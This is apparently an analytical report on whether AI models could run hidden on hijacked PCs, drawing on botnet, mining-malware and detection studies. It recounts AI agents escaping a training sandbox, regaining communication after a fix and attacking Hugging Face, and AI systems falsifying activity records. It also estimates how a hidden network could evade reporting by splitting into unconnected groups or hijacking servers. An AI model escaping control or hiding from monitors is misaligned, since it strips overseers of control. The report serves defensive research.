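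If Sality had about 800,000 machines in late 2012 and 15,000 in August 2026, it shrank by about a quarter each year. That is slower than Conficker's 37% a year, perhaps because Sality attached itself to other programs and kept spreading through shared folders and USB drives. Even so, about 98% of the botnet had disappeared before anyone disrupted it.

The gap between addresses and machines is just as large for botnets of routers and cameras. *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet* (Böck, Sundermann and colleagues, 2023) tracked two of them, Hajime and Mozi, for more than eight months. Each used about 900,000 addresses in that time but had only about 14,000 to 17,000 active machines on a typical day. Identifiers helped with the count but were imperfect, because a Hajime machine creates a new one whenever it restarts and different Mozi machines sometimes create the same one.

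The most useful figure for AI work is the number of machines online at the same time, because only those can compute anything. An estimate of computing power based on Sality's 11 million addresses would be hundreds of times too high for the botnet that CrowdStrike took down.

### How long botnets last

A botnet's lifetime consists of the years before anyone discovers it and the years between its discovery and takedown. The table gives both for eight botnets, as far as investigators know them. The sizes aren't directly comparable, because some are counts of machines and others are counts of addresses.

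| Botnet | Earliest known activity | Publicly known by | Takedown | Size | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sality | 2003 | 2003 | August 2026 | Up to 1 million machines at its peak, 15,000 at the end | Installing other malware |
| Kelihos | Late 2010 | September 2011 | 2011, 2012 and 2017 | Over 430,000 addresses in 2012 | Spam and identity theft |
| Miner | August 2011 | August 2011 | None; it stopped in March 2012 | About 38,000 machines reachable from the internet | Bitcoin mining, among others |
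| Freebuf | June 2016 | 2019 | None by April 2019 | 5,352 and 8,099 addresses behind two of its wallets | Monero mining |
| Retadup | 2017 or earlier | 2017 | July 2019 | About 850,000 computers | Monero mining |
| Popa (NetNut) | Unknown | June 2026 | July 2026 | Over 2 million devices | Renting out home internet connections |
| Unnamed botnet with servers in the Netherlands | Unknown | June 2026 | June 2026 | At least 17 million devices | Cyberattacks |
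| XCPE | Several years before 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 | Over 1.3 million TV boxes | Proxy services and advertising fraud |

#### Known but not stopped

Sality was known to be a botnet for nearly all of its 23 years. It had no central server to seize, and Rossow's team found that its members scored one another's reliability, which made it harder to insert false peers. Kapko reports that Europol dates the start of police work on the case to 2017. The technique that eventually succeeded resembled those defenders had used against GameOver Zeus in 2014 and Kelihos in 2017, so the delay wasn't only technical.

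The operator could wait because the botnet cost little to run. For its last eight years, Sality mainly distributed a program that replaced the cryptocurrency addresses victims copied, so their payments went to the operator. CrowdStrike estimates this brought in at least $150,000.

Defenders disabled the first version of the Kelihos botnet in September 2011 and the second in March 2012, but a third was still running when Rossow's team wrote about it. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* names Pyotr Levashov as the main person behind Kelihos and two earlier botnets, Waledac and Storm. Storm appeared in January 2007, ten years before Levashov's arrest.

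When a botnet depends on a central server, a takedown can also remove the malware from infected computers, which most takedowns don't do. French police and the antivirus company Avast took over the Retadup botnet's server and used it to make the malware delete itself from about 850,000 computers.

#### Active but undiscovered

The XCPE botnet had probably gone undiscovered for years. *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google concluded a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had been selling TV boxes with the malware already installed. The malware reinstalled itself if an owner removed it. *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (Krebs, 2026) adds that the takedown should cut criminals off from another 10 million devices they had infected in other ways. One of the researchers involved called the count of 1.3 million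 infected boxes "highly conservative".

Some of the evidence against XCPE came from an investigation into a much noisier botnet. Kimwolf had infected millions of TV boxes and used them for record-breaking attacks on websites and networks. This prompted the American film industry's trade association to work with Synthient, a security startup, to buy popular TV boxes and take them apart. Synthient found Videostrong's malware in one well-known brand. Research into something else also led to the discovery of PoeLLM, the botnet of AI servers.

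Popa was easier to notice because it supported a business. It had infected televisions and streaming boxes, and the proxy service NetNut rented out their internet connections. Google saw 316 separate groups of attackers using NetNut in one week of June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors*). Researchers linked Popa to NetNut's parent company, Alarum Technologies, which had marketed its software as a way for people to share their connections voluntarily. Technical reviews found that the apps gave owners no clear notice. Alarum said it would cooperate with the police.

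One security researcher's report to the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) revealed the largest botnet in the table. The investigation that followed identified 200 servers and at least 17 million infected devices, according to the NCSC (2026). Even a botnet of that size may keep running until one person notices something and tells the right agency.

The start dates in the table come from the earliest traces that investigators found, so the botnets may have run undetected for longer than the dates suggest. A known botnet that nobody can stop is also a problem for anyone worried about hidden AI, because its operator can still use the machines.

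### What mining payments reveal

Mining botnets leave evidence that other botnets don't. Analysts can usually find the operator's wallet address in the malware or in its traffic. Many mining pools publish how much they have paid each wallet and how fast its machines are working. An analyst with a single copy of the malware may therefore learn what the whole operation has earned.

Danny Huang and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, pioneered this approach in *Botcoin* (2014). The team examined more than 2,000 pieces of mining malware from 2012 and 2013 (Patringenaru, *Using Stolen Computer Processing Cycles to Mine Bitcoin*, 2014). Ten of the operations together earned at least 4,500 bitcoin over two years. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil list 14,979 bitcoin for the same study, presumably because that total includes more operations. Bitcoin's ledger is public, so the team could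 trace the earnings, most of which went to exchanges.

The victims were in more than 60 countries, according to UC San Diego. They included at least 2,600 computers in the United States that mined for ZeroAccess. Rossow's sensors recorded more than a million ZeroAccess addresses worldwide in a day, so either few of the botnet's machines were mining or the mining evidence covered only a small part of the botnet.

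#### Twelve years of mining malware

Mining Bitcoin on ordinary computers later became unprofitable, and criminals moved to Monero. Monero's ledger hides who pays whom, so Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil relied on the pools' own records for their 2019 study. They worked as follows:

1. They collected about 4.5 million malware samples from 2007 to 2019, mostly from VirusTotal and the security company Palo Alto Networks.
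2. They kept programs that showed signs of mining and that at least ten antivirus products had flagged, with an exception for files containing a wallet already linked to malware. This left about 1.02 million miners and 213,000 supporting files.
3. They inspected the files and ran them in sandboxes to find wallets and pools. About 104,000 samples yielded 16,050 wallets and other account names.
4. They grouped samples that shared a wallet, a download address or other infrastructure. This produced 11,387 campaigns, each probably the work of one operator or of several using the same infrastructure.
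5. From July 2018 to April 2019, they repeatedly checked the pools' records for payments to each wallet.

The pools had paid 2,235 Monero campaigns a total of about 741,000 coins, worth roughly $58 million and equal to 4.37% of all Monero in circulation. The ten most successful campaigns earned 60% of the total, while about 90% of campaigns earned fewer than 100 coins each. One campaign, Freebuf, earned 163,756 coins, or about $20 million.

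Since pools pay for calculations, the 4.37% also roughly measures the share of Monero mining done by hijacked machines. It reflects their combined computing power without anyone having to count them. The figure gives extra weight to the early years, when Monero issued coins faster, and it includes only operators whose malware and wallets the researchers found.

About 63% of the campaigns lasted less than a year. But of the 15 that had earned more than 10,000 coins, eight had been active for about four years, partly because a campaign earns more the longer it runs.

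Many campaigns ended when Monero's developers changed its hashing method in April 2018, October 2018 and March 2019, because each change forced all miners to update their software. By the researchers' count, 72% of campaigns had stopped by the first change, 89% by the second and 96% by the third, although some operators may not have had time to update after the last one. An infected machine with outdated software kept calculating even though its results were worthless, so a campaign can look finished in the payment record while its victims' computers are still under load.

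#### How the pools responded

Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil also reported the criminals' wallets to the largest pools. Some pools refused to ban the wallets. Minexmr cooperated more but banned only wallets with many machines connected, and botnet operators can get around that rule by hiding how many machines they have.

In October 2018, a month after the report, Minexmr banned two of Freebuf's seven wallets, and the operator moved to another pool. Freebuf's income then fell considerably, though the change of hashing method that month probably contributed. Another campaign, USA-138, also moved to a different pool after a ban, and it kept earning money after the hashing method changed.

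The payment record also has gaps. Nearly 5,000 of the account names belonged to users of Minergate, a pool that doesn't publish what it pays. The researchers also found surprisingly few files for some of the richest campaigns, including only nine samples from one that had earned about $5 million. Either those nine had infected many computers, or antivirus products had missed the campaign's other files. No later study appears to have repeated the estimate on this scale, so the 4.37% covers only the period up to April 2019, and the current figure may be very different.

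### No payment record for AI

Someone running AI models on hijacked PCs doesn't need an outside service, like a mining pool, to record how much work the machines did. The operator can use the output directly, to write phishing messages or plan an attack. An AI system that ran copies of itself on such machines wouldn't need customers either.

If an operator sold the AI's output, the sales could leave evidence. Investigators might buy access, follow payments to a known wallet or seize a customer database like Superstar's. But the income would be a poor measure of the amount of computing, because the seller sets the price and may get some of the AI from stolen accounts. A mining pool's payments are a much better measure because they depend on the work done.

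Researchers would also have no total to compare the income with. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil could calculate a share because the number of Monero coins in existence is public. Nobody has a similar total for the world's AI computations, so researchers could not estimate the hidden share this way even if they found several botnets and knew what each had earned.

### Botnets that nobody has found

The table of eight botnets includes only those that somebody found, so it is a poor guide to how long botnets usually stay hidden. If criminals ran ten botnets, and researchers found eight within two years and never found the other two, the record would make it look as if discovery takes two years at most.

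Researchers can sometimes estimate what they have missed by comparing two collections. Ecologists do this with animals: they catch and mark some, then check how many of a second catch already have marks. Of the 1.23 million files in Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil's study, 956,252 came from VirusTotal and 628,915 from Palo Alto Networks, so about 356,000 were in both collections. If the collections were independent, the estimated total would be:

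956,252 × 628,915 ÷ 356,000 = about 1.69 million files

Both collections together would then have missed about 460,000 files, or 27% of the total. The true number is probably higher, because security companies share samples, which increases the overlap and lowers the estimate. The study also left out nearly all files that fewer than ten antivirus products had flagged, so the calculation gives almost no information about miners that most products fail to recognise. One campaign can use thousands of files, so the number of missed botnets can't be worked out from the number of missed files.

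Other limits apply only to particular kinds of botnet. A botnet that sends spam or scans the internet at random will eventually reach a spam trap or a darknet, so a very large one could hardly go unnoticed for long. A contributor to CircleID argued in an older opinion piece that nobody could ever count all infected machines, only limited groups such as those sending spam. Hidden miners can't have earned more than all the coins in existence, and anything known about legitimate miners lowers that maximum. Neither limit would apply to a botnet that only runs small AI models.

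Inspecting a random sample of computers would put an upper limit on the size of any kind of botnet. If experts thoroughly examined 3,000 randomly chosen PCs and found no hidden AI, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 PCs had it. Among a billion PCs, there could still be almost a million infected machines. To rule out 100,000 with the same confidence, the experts would need to examine about 30,000 PCs and find nothing. They would also have to recognise a hidden model, and include owners who would rather not let a stranger look through their computer.

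## From detection rates to the size of a hidden network

Nobody has reported a botnet of home PCs running AI models, so researchers can only estimate how long one might last and how large it might grow. A few of the inputs below come from the detection record. The rest are assumptions unless they come from a named case.

### The chance that somebody reports it

Suppose a network has N machines, and each has the same probability p of leading to a report in a given month. A report here means that somebody passes on enough evidence for an analyst to study the malware. One machine goes unreported with probability 1 − p. If the machines are independent of one another, all N go unreported with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one report is:

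1 − (1 − p)^N

| Monthly chance per machine | 1,000 machines | 10,000 machines | 100,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 63% | Over 99.99% | Practically 100% |
| 0.0001 | 10% | 63% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.00001 | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Let p be the chance that a given machine leads to a report in a given month. With 10,000 machines, a report within a month is nearly certain if p is 1 in 1,000, but has only about a 10% chance if p is 1 in 100,000. The lower value is plausible. If 1 owner in 100 notices something odd in a month, 1 in 10 of those investigates, and 1 in 100 of those sends the file to a security company, p is 1 in 100,000. At that rate, the chance of a report within a year is still about 70%.

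Two earlier cases give rough values for p. Players exposed the ESEA gaming league's miner after about two weeks on some 14,000 computers. That is one report in about 6,400 machine-months, which suggests a p of about 0.00015, though with only one event, any value from about 0.000004 to 0.0006 would be consistent. SETI@home ran on 5,000 school computers in Arizona for nine years, or 540,000 machine-months, apparently without anyone tracing and reporting it. That would put p below about 0.000006.

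The school case also shows why the formula can mislead. All 5,000 computers had the same administrator, who had installed the program, so adding another thousand computers would hardly have raised the chance of a report. The same problem can arise with home PCs if they all run security software that doesn't recognise the malware.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the common security products recognise a network's malware, which makes p 0.001 on every machine, and a 50% chance that they all miss it, which makes p 0.000001. The chance that somebody reports a network of 10,000 machines within a month is then about 50%, because a report is almost certain if the products recognise the malware and very unlikely if they all miss it. With 100,000 machines, the chance rises only to 55%. Putting the average p of about 0.0005 into the formula would wrongly give 99% for the network of 10,000.

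After the first report, the link between machines helps defenders instead. Finding the first machine might take years, but once internet providers know which server the operator uses, finding the next several thousand might take only days. The formula therefore helps estimate the wait for the first report, but is of little use for estimating what share of the machines anyone will eventually find.

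### How many machines stay infected

Once gains and losses balance, a network's size is the number of machines it gains per day times the average number of days each one stays. If an operator infects 1,000 PCs a day and each stays infected for 30 days on average, the network has 30,000 machines. Under the earlier starting assumptions about a botnet's computing power, that is about 30 H100-equivalents. Maintaining a network of a million machines with the same average stay would take more than 33,000 new infections a day.

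The network takes time to reach this size. If every machine has a 1-in-30 chance of removal each day, the network reaches 63% of its final size after 30 days and 95% after 90. The calculation also requires the mean time a machine stays infected, which can be far above the median if a few machines stay infected for years. Using Mandiant's median dwell time of 14 days would therefore underestimate the network's size.

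Faster removal limits the network's size even if no one sees the whole network. An owner who reinstalls Windows or a company that wipes a laptop reduces the average time machines stay infected, even without knowing that other infected machines exist. If such people cut that average from 30 days to 10, the network shrinks to 10,000 machines unless the operator infects new machines faster.

But the effect depends a great deal on which machines they clean. Suppose half of the new machines have good monitoring and stay infected for 10 days, while the other half have none and stay infected for 50. The average is still 30 days, but 25,000 of the 30,000 machines are now unmonitored. Halving the infection time on the monitored machines removes 2,500 machines from the network, compared with 12,500 for the unmonitored ones.

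The calculation changes if the malware spreads by itself, because a larger network then gains machines faster. If each infected machine infects another every 20 days and stays infected for 30, it infects 1.5 others on average, and the network grows until it runs short of vulnerable machines. If defenders shorten the infection to 15 days, each machine infects 0.75 others on average and the network dies out. They could do this without counting the machines or identifying the operator.

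### A million false alarms

Defenders might try to find hidden AI by scanning very large numbers of computers. Suppose a security company scans 100 million PCs, of which 10,000 run a hidden model, with a detector that has 97% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector would correctly flag 9,700 PCs and wrongly flag about a million, so just under 1% of the flagged PCs would be running a hidden model.

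Checking every alert, at ten minutes each, would take about 168,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 90 people. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for half of the alerts to be real. Most of the laboratory tests described earlier used far too few harmless examples to measure a rate that low.

A second check could help if it made different mistakes from the first. One that confirmed 90% of the real cases and only 1% of the false ones would leave 8,730 real alerts and about 10,000 false ones. But if both checks looked for a neural network's arithmetic, they would flag the same legitimate programs, so the second would have to look for signs of a break-in.

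Low precision hinders cleaning up a network much more than discovering it, because one real case can be enough for discovery. If analysts picked alerts at random and examined each computer thoroughly, they would need about 310 alerts for a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden model. Even if recall fell to 17%, the share of malware that Kaya and colleagues' detectors caught on real endpoints, analysts would need only about 1,800 for the same chance.

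A large security company could easily examine a few thousand computers thoroughly. Getting access to them is harder, since owners may refuse and an automatic alert rarely includes everything an analyst needs. Nobody has measured how well any detector finds hidden AI on ordinary PCs, so both the 97% and the 1% could be far too optimistic.

### From a flagged machine to a stopped network

Flagging a machine doesn't stop a network. Somebody also has to analyse the malware, recognise that it is there to run AI, and cut the operator off from the other machines. A delay can arise at each point:

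| Event | What could delay it |
|---|---|
| A machine is flagged | No monitoring, or security software that doesn't recognise the malware |
| The malware is analysed | The software deletes the file automatically, or the owner wipes the PC |
| Its purpose is recognised as AI | The analyst has the installer but not the model |
| The network is stopped | No central server to seize, or owners and servers in many countries |

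An analyst should quickly recognise that an infection is meant to run AI if the model is still on the machine, because a 20 GB file of parameters is hard to explain otherwise. But security software may block a small installer before it downloads the model, and the analyst then sees only ordinary malware. An operator can also give new work to machines infected long ago, so defenders might know about a botnet for years without knowing that it had started to run AI.

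Historically, the longest delays have come before anyone flags a machine and after the network is widely known. Miners stayed on some OpenWebUI servers for over a year before researchers reported them, and Sality survived for 23 years after its discovery. The wait for the first useful report is probably the longest delay for a network that depends on one server, but a well-built peer-to-peer network may take longer to stop than to find.

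We have dates for several of these events from an incident in the summer of 2026 in which the operators were AI agents. OpenAI was training the agents when they broke out of their restricted environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The dates come from an OpenAI talk, which the software developer Simon Willison turned into a timeline (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

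| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent first tries to attack one of OpenAI's internal servers |
| 26 May | Agents gain indirect access to the internet |
| 4 July | Their activity overloads the server; OpenAI revokes stolen credentials and repairs the flaw |
| 8 July | Agents find another way to communicate |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that autonomous AI agents attacked it |
| 19 July | OpenAI identifies the attack on its own server and begins to revoke more credentials |
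| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents were behind the attack on Hugging Face |

The longest delay was the 57 days between the first attempted attack and the overload. OpenAI's first attempt to stop the agents then worked for only four days, and another 12 days passed before the company connected them with Hugging Face. By then, Hugging Face had already revoked the credentials that OpenAI called about.

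All of this happened on OpenAI's own hardware, with staff and logs to investigate it, and most home PCs have neither. The agents were also unusually active; a few small models answering occasional requests would not have overloaded anything.

### Could anyone shut down a hidden network?

In 2024, METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do on their own, published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which AI agents copy themselves and get their own computing power. The analysis concluded that shutting down the agents' hidden clusters of computers would probably be impractical. Much of the debate about this conclusion concerns hardware that agents would buy or rent. The conclusion also applies to hijacked machines, although their owners may notice something.

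The case for METR's conclusion is that agents could split into dozens or hundreds of groups that share no servers, accounts or software, so finding one group would not help investigators find the next. Governments have rarely managed to eliminate every part of an insurgency or a criminal hacking network, even with large budgets. No one has authority over all the machines, either. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) argues that once an agent leaves its original hardware and starts to copy itself, there is "no single off switch". *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise concludes that no party could enforce a shutdown across all the organisations involved.

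Splitting a hidden network into unconnected groups could limit how many machines each report exposes. For 10,000 machines and the p of 0.00015 from the ESEA case, the reporting formula gives about 1.5 reports a month. If the machines form a single network, the first report might expose all of them. If they form 100 unconnected groups of 100, the reporting rate is the same, but each report exposes only 100 machines. The operator would lose about 150 machines a month and could replace them by infecting five a day.

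Critics of METR's conclusion reply that the more machines the agents use and the more work they do, the more owners, victims and network operators can notice them. The agents also need money or a constant supply of new victims, and getting either leaves evidence. On this view, a network large enough to matter would attract a response long before it became impossible to stop.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this reply in *Signals in the Noise*. They interviewed 14 experts about how outsiders could detect AI systems that had escaped human control, and identified 12 kinds of evidence. They consider traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models the most reliable place to look, because an agent that depends on such a model has to contact one of those companies for every step of its reasoning. But they find that outsiders can see less as agents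 move to local hardware, and a hijacked PC with its own model is an extreme case of that. They rate detecting unexpected copies across other infrastructure as valuable but hard without access that only regulators could require.

Bollinger's team could not test these methods on a real case, because nobody had confirmed one when they published in June 2026. The attack on Hugging Face became public the following month.

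It is also in dispute whether the size of the models would give a network away. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025) argues that intruders have repeatedly moved hundreds of gigabytes without timely detection, in cases that include the theft of data from the health insurer Anthem and a 2024 leak at AT&T. An operator could also install the full model only on machines that can run it well and put a tiny program on the rest. These cases show that a large transfer can escape notice at the time, but somebody discovered each one later. The intruders also needed to copy the data only once, while an AI network has to stay hidden for as long as it works.

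#### How much each side has to concede

The two sides disagree less than they first seem to. People who think it impractical to eliminate every hidden group can still doubt that such groups could ever control a large share of the world's AI chips, and critics can accept that a few small groups would survive.

It therefore matters what a small group of PCs could do. Under the earlier starting assumptions, 100 hijacked PCs supply about a tenth of an H100, which might keep three or so mid-sized models running on the better graphics cards. By the earlier estimate, the first highly capable hacking agents would need tens to hundreds of H100s, which means at least 10,000 PCs. With 10,000 PCs, the p from the ESEA case gives a 78% chance each month of at least one report. Splitting the PCs into unconnected groups would limit the damage from each report, but the groups could then no longer run one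 large model together.

An operator could get around this trade-off by hijacking AI servers. Ten servers with eight H100s each would supply 80 H100s, and under the reporting formula, so few machines are much less likely to produce a report. Even if each server had a 10% chance of leading to a report every month, all ten would go unreported for a month 35% of the time, but for three months only 4% of the time. The operator would therefore need either much better concealment or a steady supply of new servers.

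METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is more cautious about what current agents can do. It assessed AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, using non-public information from all four companies. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not yet make such a deployment highly robust against the companies' security measures, but METR expected that to change substantially within months.

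This assessment concerns agents inside AI companies, where the company controls the hardware, so it doesn't settle the 2024 argument. Surviving there may be harder than surviving on scattered PCs, where nobody can check every machine. But the agents would first have to escape the company and infect those PCs, and they might have to run on a smaller model there.

The attack on Hugging Face provides evidence for both sides. Heavy activity exposed the agents on 4 July, as the critics would predict. Four days later the agents were communicating again, even though a single company owned the server they were using and had just repaired it.

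### How a capable AI operator could change the rates

Most of the historical rates come from human operators who had limited time and often reused their tools. A capable AI could change the number of machines infected per day, how long they stay infected, and how quickly an operator recovers from a takedown.

The small botnet mentioned earlier, which a Russian-speaking hacker ran with the help of Google's AI, provides evidence about recovery. TrendAI's *Six Minutes to Compromise* analyses 200 logs of the hacker's sessions from March and April 2026. When security software began to block the old command-and-control server, the hacker told the AI to study a short migration guide, and the AI had a replacement running in six minutes. All the infected machines were back in contact after two hours and 40 minutes, including time the hacker spent on a break. The hacker wrote 11% of the text in the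 logs, and the AI wrote the rest.

The botnet consisted of eight computers in a dental clinic, so these times may not apply to a network of 100,000. Human operators have also recovered from blocked servers, as PoeLLM's did about a dozen times. AI mainly reduces the skill and effort that recovery takes. TrendAI still considers takedowns effective but expects them to have less impact. It recommends blocking the malware's connections and watching for attempts to reconnect. If defenders instead take control of the machines or delete the malware from them, as French police did with Retadup, a replacement server is useless to the operator.

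AI can also rewrite a program whenever security software recognises it, which makes lists of known files and addresses less effective. Changing how the program behaves is harder. The clinic's computers still contacted the server at regular intervals, and detectors can look for that pattern whatever the program is called.

The number of new infections could rise more sharply. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, demonstrated a worm that runs freely available language models on the machines it infects and generates a separate attack for each new target. Defenders could stop older worms such as WannaCry by fixing the one flaw they used, but that does much less against a worm that can look for others. Each new infection also costs the attacker nothing, since the victims supply the computing power.

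The worm doesn't depend on a commercial AI service either, so no provider can refuse its requests or close its account. Such refusals can matter, as when the hacker in TrendAI's logs asked Google's AI to write a self-spreading program and moved on to something else after it declined.

An AI operator might also get better at avoiding attention. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to forecast AI progress at OpenAI and now runs a research nonprofit, warned US senators in September that the same kind of misbehaviour by much more capable systems could go unnoticed until it was too late (Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). One reason is that AI systems have already tried to falsify records of their activity. His forecast concerns AI companies' internal systems, but falsified records would also make a hijacked computer harder to investigate.

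An operator that stays quiet by using each PC for one hour a day instead of eight needs eight times as many PCs for the same output. The total number of reports falls only if each PC becomes less than one-eighth as likely to be reported. That might happen on gaming PCs, where owners notice noise and heat, but probably not on computers where security software looks for the break-in rather than for heavy processor use.

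### What AI-assisted defenders could do

Defenders also use AI. Hugging Face detected and analysed the attack largely with AI, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Security Affairs' *AI Agents Turned Into Attackers* reports that language models reviewed more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions and reconstructed the attack within hours, work that would have taken people days. Commercial models had refused to help because their safety systems flagged the attack data as dangerous, so Hugging Face ran a freely available model on its own hardware.

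AI could do the same for the million false alarms in the scanning example. If an AI review cost 10 cents per alert, reviewing them all would cost about $100,000, far less than 90 salaries. People could then focus on the few thousand alerts that still looked suspicious. But the AI would need good evidence about each computer, and home PCs don't keep the detailed records that Hugging Face had.

Faster analysis also shortens only part of the delay. If a network goes unnoticed for a year, cutting the analysis from three days to three hours reduces the total delay by less than 1%. Defenders would gain much more from using AI to search for the first infected machine.

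The earlier example of 1,000 new machines a day shows how these changes might combine. As before, half of the new machines have monitoring and stay infected for 10 days, and the rest stay infected for 50. The factors of two are assumptions, since nobody has measured how AI affects either rate.

| Change | New machines per day | Average stay | Size of network |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 30 days | 30,000 |
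| Operator infects twice as many machines | 2,000 | 30 days | 60,000 |
| Operator also doubles every machine's stay | 2,000 | 60 days | 120,000 |
| Defenders halve the stay on monitored machines | 1,000 | 27.5 days | 27,500 |
| Defenders halve the stay on all machines | 1,000 | 15 days | 15,000 |
| Operator doubles both rates, defenders halve every stay | 2,000 | 30 days | 60,000 |

If AI makes good security teams twice as fast but doesn't help anyone else, the network shrinks by only 8%. But an AI operator can look for the machines with the weakest protection. To help defenders as much as it helps such an operator, AI would have to protect the gaming PCs and neglected servers that nobody monitors now, perhaps as part of the antivirus software that comes with the computer.
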